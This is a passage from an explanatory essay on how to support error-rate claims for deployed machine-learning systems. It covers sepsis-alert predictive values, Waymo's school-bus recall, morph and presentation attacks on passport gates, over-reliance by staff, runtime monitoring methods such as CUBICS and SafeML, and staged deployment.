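Sensitivity and specificity describe how the model treats people whose condition is already known. Staff who receive an alarm need the reverse, the probability that this patient is ill. It is called the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. The first term represents the true alarms, and the last term of the denominator represents the false ones.

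The model had a higher specificity at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct at MetroHealth because sepsis was less common there. The table applies the formula to each site at both prevalences.

| Measured rates | PPV if 1.8% have sepsis | PPV if 6.4% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth (sensitivity 60%, specificity 96%) | 22% | 51% |
| Oregon (sensitivity 60%, specificity 88%) | 8% | 25% |

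The 22% and the 25% differ slightly from the values Wong and colleagues measured because the published specificities are rounded. If Oregon's version kept its error rates in a population like MetroHealth's, the share of alarms that were correct would fall from about one in four to one in twelve, but a safety case that gave only sensitivity and specificity would not need to change.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. They do if only the proportion of sick patients changes, and sick and healthy patients each look as they did in the test. Liu and colleagues use the term "label shift" for a change in how common each label is. In medicine, the mix of cases usually changes as well. Suppose a test detects 70% of mild cases and 95% of advanced ones. Its sensitivity is 82.5% in a specialist clinic where half of the cases are advanced, and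 75% in a screening programme where four out of five cases are mild.

Specificity can change for a similar reason. Sepsis patients are easier to tell apart from healthy people than from people with another serious infection. A hospital that uses a published sensitivity therefore has to show that its patients have a similar range of severity to those in the original study, and it needs its own prevalence in any case. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that prevalence and the case definition both strongly influence the reported performance of sepsis models.

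### Stopped school buses

In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall of software that had let its robotaxis drive past stopped school buses. *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes the company's claim, in the same statement, that its cars had "twelve times fewer" injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. The software could have had this fault and the crash rate could still have been that low, because the cars seldom meet a stopped school bus.

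In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, near children getting off. Waymo's cars had covered 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

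By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 school-bus violations by Waymo vehicles, according to an official's email to the company (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's lawyer complained that five of these came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo says it had made its updates by 17 November. The recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles. By the end of January, Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine, reports Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Austin's evidence came from video cameras on the buses.

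In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the fault. The agency said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported the update complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

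Crash statistics could not have revealed this fault early. Driving past a stopped bus causes a crash only if a child steps out at that moment, and Waymo said in January that none of the incidents had involved a collision. By the zero-failure formula, 24 such passes without a collision show only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per pass, so the risk to children could still be unacceptably high.

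How large the fault appears also depends on the unit. Waymo said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week, but it did not say how many of those buses were stopped with their lights flashing. If 1,000 a week were, over 20 weeks, the 32 violations in the two cities would be 1 in 625 such encounters, and the true rate could be higher because other districts may have had violations too. At two million miles a week over the same period, the 32 violations are fewer than one per million miles.

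Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS that he was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, and mentioned that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. Comparing them fairly requires the number of stopped school buses each group encountered, which the published counts don't include.

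A lack of citations since March has the same weakness. A citation requires somebody to record the violation, and the period includes the summer holidays. Waymo could give much stronger evidence by reviewing its cars' recordings of every stopped bus.

In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls for rare situations, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police or other emergency staff direct the traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California had just barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered construction zones. A developer could find many such situations before launch by going through the traffic laws and staging each one on a closed road. For the buses, the tests would include different light patterns and long stops, because the recalled software could let the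 car drive on after it had slowed or stopped.

### Forged photographs and fake faces

Tests with ordinary travellers leave out people who try to deceive a passport gate. They might use a morph, which is a passport photograph that blends two faces so that both people may be able to travel on the same document. They might also attempt a presentation attack, in which they show the camera something other than their own unaltered face, such as a mask or a printed picture.

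An attacker will look for an input that the software gets wrong and use it repeatedly, rather than drawing inputs at random. At a false match rate of 0.1%, someone who uses a random stranger's passport gets through about once in 1,000 attempts. But if the passport photo is a morph, a blend of two people's faces, and resembles both closely enough to pass the threshold, either of them may get through nearly every time. The 0.1% is still correct for honest travellers and random impostors, but it doesn't apply to someone using a morph.

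NIST tests software that detects face morphs, and in 2025 it published guidance on using such software. Some detectors examine only the suspect photograph. The best of these detected up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, if developers had trained them on morphs made with the same software as the test morphs. Detection could fall well below 40% for morphs made with unfamiliar software. Other detectors compare the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as a live picture taken at the gate. The best of these detected between 72% and 90% of morphs, depending on the morphing software.

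A safety case should use the lowest of these rates that applies. Averaging over all the morphing software tested would mean assuming that forgers choose their tools at random, but a forger who learns which tool works best will use it.

Morphs are also rare, so most alarms are false. If 100 of a million passport photographs are morphs, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs, it will flag 90 morphs and about 10,000 genuine photographs.

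In 2023, NIST tested 82 programs against nine kinds of presentation attack, in which someone shows a fake to a camera. Some programs were good at detecting two or three kinds, but none caught all nine. The test covered only software that works on ordinary images, so it did not measure gates with depth or infrared sensors. Because detection varies by kind of attack, "detects presentation attacks" is too vague for a claim. The claim has to name each kind and give a separate rate for it, and even those rates may not cover a new kind of mask.

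### Staff who trust the output too much

Many safety cases rely on a person to catch the model's errors, but that person can also introduce errors. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus whose lights were flashing. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker replied "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus. The investigators have not yet determined the cause, and one incident gives no error rate. But a safety case that relies on remote workers needs a measured rate of their wrong answers to such questions.

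People also make different errors when they have seen the software's answer. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases, and so does a doctor working alone. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same case only 1% of the time. But if the model's "clear" result reassures the doctor, who then catches only 40% of the cases the model missed, both miss 6% of cases. This is another way two safeguards can fail together, as the camera and radar do.

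Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of over-reliance in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half the doctors received only sound advice, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and about 73% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If all of the loss came from the three cases with bad advice, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, so training alone did not protect them sufficiently.

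The trial was small, and written cases lack much of what a doctor learns at the bedside. Errors were also far more frequent than would be acceptable in a commercial product. Doctors who see bad advice half the time have good reason to become suspicious, so over-reliance could be worse where errors are rare. An image classifier would probably have an effect in the same direction, though perhaps not of the same size.

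Too many false alarms can have the opposite effect and lead staff to stop responding. In the 2026 sepsis study, Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. At ten minutes per alert, that is 3.5 to nearly 6 hours of work. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were correct remained low. If busy staff ignored half of the alerts for patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 60% would fall to 30% in practice.

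### Tests that would have revealed each problem

Most of these tests are possible before launch. A hospital can run the sepsis model silently, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians, so that alarms can't influence the diagnoses.

| Condition | Broken assumption | Case | Test that would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Images in service are as clear as those in the test | Eye screening in Thai clinics | Photograph every patient who comes to several ordinary clinics, and count rejected images and missed appointments |
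| Changed population and practice | Patients and the definition of a case are the same everywhere | Epic's first sepsis model | Run the model silently at each hospital, and count only alarms that come before doctors suspect sepsis |
| Changed prevalence | An alarm means the same wherever the model is used | Epic's second sepsis model at Oregon and MetroHealth | Calculate the PPV from local prevalence, then check it in the silent run |
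| Rare situation | A low average crash rate covers every situation | Waymo cars and stopped school buses | Stage stopped buses with varied lights and long waits, and report a separate error rate |
| Opponent | Nobody chooses inputs to cause errors | Morphed passport photographs | Attack the detector with morphs from software its developers have not seen, and report the lowest detection rate |
| People in the loop | Staff catch the model's errors independently | Doctors with faulty chatbot advice | Plant errors at a realistic frequency during normal work, and measure how many staff catch |

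## Can monitoring in service keep a claim true?

Manufacturers usually settle an error-rate claim before release, but conditions in service can later make it wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, argue that any assessment made before operation may be mistaken, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of badly mistaken assessments. Many safety researchers therefore propose updating the claim with data from use.

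UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Engineers attach each one to a claim in the safety case, and if the measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt. Some indicators, such as the number of accidents, show harm that has already happened, while others, such as the number of uncertain classifications, can give an early warning. Developers can also collect data without risk by running a component in "shadow mode", in which it processes live inputs but does not affect what the vehicle does.

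### What to log, and how to establish the truth

Counting errors in service requires the correct answer for each case, which is hard to establish when the system's action changes the outcome. Salako and Muhammad describe a procedure for their driving monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes.

1. The car logs every decision with the software version, the sensor inputs and the operating conditions. One decision counts as one test, however many camera images went into it.

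2. The analysts fix a rule for the correct answer that does not depend on the monitor's own score. For example, intervening is correct if the planned movement would have broken a defined safety condition.

3. If the monitor allowed the movement and nothing else interfered, later recordings show whether that was right.

4. If the monitor intervened, the analysts reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. They simulate the planned movement from the data logged before the intervention, and may also have to model how other road users would have reacted.

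5. They sort the results by operating conditions and count false alarms and misses separately.

In their made-up log, the monitor intervenes when the car is 22.4 metres from an object and approaching it at 7.3 metres per second. The reconstruction shows that this was a false alarm. Two decisions later, at 20.9 metres and the same approach speed, the monitor allows the movement, and the recording shows that it should have intervened.

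The evidence for the two error rates therefore differs in quality. Misses can be observed directly, but identifying false alarms depends on a simulation. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the simulation may not establish what would have happened.

Logging on this scale is possible. In an American field trial of vehicle safety warnings, researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts then classified the warnings as valid, false or missed.

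Errors are easier to check when a component only reports what is present. In the invented crossing example, the signal's response does not change whether somebody was on the crossing, so a reviewer can check the recording. Predictions are harder to check because acting on them can change the outcome. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the patient may never become ill enough to count as a case, and a useful alarm then looks false.

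### CUBICS and separate records for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to pooling all field data into one error rate, because a component can work well in clear weather and badly in fog. Their method keeps a separate record for each situation.

1. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rain, night".

2. For each situation, they state a guarantee about the component, such as how often it detects a person. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the method assigns *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2) to belief in the guarantee, *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) to disbelief and the remaining 2/(*r* + *s* + 2) to uncertainty. This notation comes from subjective logic, a way of calculating with beliefs that keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. By default, half of the uncertainty counts towards the estimated success rate.

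3. They also estimate how often each situation occurs, with its own uncertainty.

4. Each new observation updates the records. If the system is only 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

5. Weighting each guarantee by the frequency of its situation gives an overall estimate.

Herd and colleagues tried this on an object detector, using 10,000 labelled road images. The table gives some of the results for detecting people.

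| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show the poor result in fog. Combining the separate records gives the same overall rate, 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because this method accounts for how little anyone knows about the rare situations.

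Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a situation that needs more testing or a restriction on use, but the evidence of poor detection in those conditions is stronger than that suggests. If the 22 people were independent tests, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be about 8% to 45%, well below the average. However, several of them may have been in the same image, so the tests may not be independent.

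The fractional updates can make a dangerous situation look safer than it is. Suppose a detector misses 50% of people in fog and 2% in clear weather, and fog and clear weather are equally common. If the weather sensor is right 80% of the time, and the system always assigns its reading a probability of 80%, the method gives a miss rate of about 35% for fog and 17% for clear weather. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under harder conditions, the estimates for those conditions also became too optimistic.

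The method also gives old data as much weight as new data. If a component missed 1% of 10,000 cases, and a scratched lens then made it miss 20% of the next 500, the combined miss rate would be only 1.9%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that the overall estimate leaves out any situation nobody has defined.

### A penalty for every violation

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) want confidence in a claim to fall as soon as something goes wrong. Their example is a component that detects traffic cones at roadworks.

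1. In tests before release, the component detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The team then adds uncertainty because the test data may not be good enough.

2. In operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the component misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

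3. The monitor turns each group of ten frames into an opinion of the same form. Eight good frames and two violations give a belief of 0.67, with 0.17 each for disbelief and uncertainty.

4. The method adds this evidence to the existing opinion about the claim, then moves some of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations.

The last step deliberately departs from Bayesian statistics. If the team added ten bad frames to the original test counts, the detection rate would fall only from 95.7% to 95.3%, and nobody would react. In the simulated drives, the penalty makes belief drop at once and recover slowly. Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators could respond by changing settings or adding human supervision, and could avoid overreacting by waiting to see whether a drop persists.

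The result is more useful as a warning signal than as an error rate. A component that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in its performance would rise. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, so a long drive without roadworks would make the detector look better. The method assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, though they may show the same cones in the same light.

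### SafeML and unfamiliar inputs

SafeML looks for inputs that differ statistically from the training data, without needing to know the correct answers. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following one with a human driver.

1. A classifier reads a traffic sign, for example as a 60 km/h limit.

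2. SafeML compares the colours of the image with those of the training images for that sign. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total change that would turn one distribution of colour values into the other.

3. Random resampling gives a p-value for red, green and blue, which is the chance of a distance at least this large if the image came from the same source as the training images. The formula flags the image if any of the three values is 0.01 or less, although one sentence in the paper describes the opposite rule.

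4. The flag goes into a Bayesian network together with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the one in front and the quality of its sensors. The network calculates the probability of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

| SafeML flag | Speed compared with the limit the classifier read | Fully safe | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | below | 42.5% | 4.1% |
| No | above | 10.2% | 4.0% |
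| Yes | below | 2.4% | 54.1% |
| Yes | above | 3.0% | 42.5% |

When SafeML raises a flag, critical failure is the most probable state even if speed and distance are normal, and the vehicle switches to a simpler cruise control. The 54.1% figure depends on the probabilities in the network, so it is not the share of flagged signs that the classifier gets wrong.

SafeML flagged the misread signs that Arshadizadeh and colleagues list in their main test, including a very dark image. But in a later comparison, the classifier had read the sign correctly in two of the eight flagged cases. The researchers regard such false alarms as harmless and admit that SafeML also misses some errors, but they give no overall rate for either.

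Even if the p-values worked as intended, SafeML would flag between 1% and 3% of ordinary images, because it makes three comparisons. A vehicle that passed 200 signs a day would fall back unnecessarily two to six times. The real figure could be higher, since one photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than thousands taken in all kinds of light. Running SafeML on a large sample of correctly read signs would show how often it flags them.

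### The monitor's own error rate

A monitor's error rate is another claim that needs evidence. Testers usually measure it on cases they have chosen, as they do with rules for rejecting unknown classes, so the result may not apply to a change nobody expected. A monitor can also cause harm. In SMIRK, the check for unfamiliar images rejected many correct detections of a construction worker.

In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) make the monitor a separate claim in the argument. In their example, a classifier recognises 500 of 510 construction signs, which gives a lower bound of 96.4%. The safety case assumes that the camera is working within its intended conditions, and a monitor is supposed to switch the function off if it isn't. Because they have no evidence about the monitor, they assign it complete uncertainty, which reduces the lower bound for the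 whole claim to 89.6%.

That is still generous, because their lower bound for the assumption about the camera is only 78%. A cautious assessor who gave the monitor no credit would multiply 0.78 by 0.964 and get 75%.

Misses are the hardest errors to monitor because they often leave no trace. Neither CUBICS nor the method with the penalty solves this problem, because both need someone to supply the truth, which came from labelled images in one case and a simulator in the other. SafeML can flag a missed hazard without being given the truth, but only if the input looks unusual. In the sign example, it also needs an image to check, so it cannot flag a sign that the vehicle never found.

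Comparing sensors can reveal some of the camera's misses. Suppose there are 210 obstructions at the invented crossing. The radar detects 200 of them, the camera misses 10 of those 200, and both sensors miss the remaining 10 obstructions. Staff who assume the radar detects every obstruction will calculate a miss rate of 5% for the camera, but the real rate is 20 out of 210, or 9.5%.

Monitoring also gives a later warning when events are rare. The invented crossing has about 36 obstructions a year. If the camera's miss rate rose to 5%, there would be a 16% chance of no misses in the first year, even if staff checked every recording. It would take 59 obstructions, or more than a year and a half, to have a 95% chance of at least one miss. Staff could detect the rise sooner by staging obstructions at regular intervals. Herd and Heinemann also mention a proposal for "meta-SPIs", indicators of whether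 the other safety performance indicators are working.

### What carries over to a new version?

Developers often respond to field data by retraining the model, but this undermines the evidence they have collected. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 2,000 obstructions and the new one misses 15 of the same 2,000. The miss rate has fallen, but if the old version had detected 9 of those 15, the update has introduced 9 new errors. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only between significant updates, which include further training and a change of threshold.

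However, discarding all the old evidence is wasteful if there are good reasons to think the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to give the old evidence partial credit. It begins with the simpler case of a car whose software stays the same while the season changes.

Their assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios in winter, and equally confident about summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

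After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that these 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

The two percentages seem too high for a worst case. At least one prior that fits all the stated beliefs gives only about 83% without the winter evidence and 85% with it. This prior includes a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter but fails slightly more often than 1 in 1,000 times in summer. No amount of winter driving can rule out such a car, which is also why the benefit of old evidence levels off.

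New software is harder to deal with, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave it to future work. Zhao and colleagues considered a case in which version A of a self-driving car had covered 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 80% confident that version B was safer. Version B still had to drive another 69 million miles without a death before the assessor could be 95% confident that it met the required level of safety. The assessor started with a direct belief that version A met its goal, but only a weaker belief about version B, that it was safer than A. Developers who argue from old evidence therefore need to support separate claims that the old version was good and that the new one is no worse.

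### Staged deployment

The same shortage of evidence affects the first release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* describes a circular problem in which developers can resolve the uncertainty only by putting many cars on the road, but the uncertainty makes that hard to justify. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a gradual rollout. Limiting early use keeps the risk of an accident acceptable, and safe operation then supports use on a larger scale.

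Strigini (2025) illustrates why the start matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in an accident rate of 1 in 10 million missions, but thinks the rate could be 1 in 100 if the safety analysis is wrong. The average accident rate is then about 1 in 1,000 missions, almost entirely because of the 10% doubt.

Accident-free missions reduce that figure. If the rate in the doubtful case could be anything up to 1 in 100, the worst possible average falls to about 1 in 25,000 after 1,000 missions and 1 in 250,000 after 10,000. From then on, an operator who wants to keep the chance of an accident in the next stage below 1% can run about a quarter as many missions as it has completed so far, then reassess. Each stage can therefore be larger than the last, although growth is slow at first.

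This works only if the later missions resemble the earlier ones. A robotaxi company that starts in a dry city with wide streets cannot use those trips to justify the same growth in a snowy one. Because accident counts can miss faults like the one with stopped school buses, the operator should also set limits for near misses and traffic violations, and decide before each stage what would stop the rollout. The public also bears some of the risk of the early stages, so even a small expected number of accidents needs justification.

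### Changes agreed in advance

Medical regulators face a similar problem when a maker wants to improve a device repeatedly. In the United States, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without applying again each time. Ropes & Gray (2024) reported final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

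FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The maker can include the plan in a 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval submission. The guidance is not legally binding (Knobbe Martens), and some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

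The plan for a hypothetical retinal scanner might allow retraining for a new type of camera. It could require new images from patients whose data the developers have not used before, and a lower confidence bound of at least 85% for sensitivity. It would also have to cover side effects, such as more false alarms among older patients.

Such a plan helps because the maker chooses the test before seeing the result. But an approved plan is not evidence that a future version will pass, so every update still needs its own test. The target should also stay fixed, because performance can gradually decline if each version is compared only with the one before it. Even with new data each time, repeated attempts give bad versions more chances to pass by luck, as with a reused test set. Hospitals can reduce the harm by first running each update silently beside the old version, and by keeping the old version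 ready in case the new one does worse.
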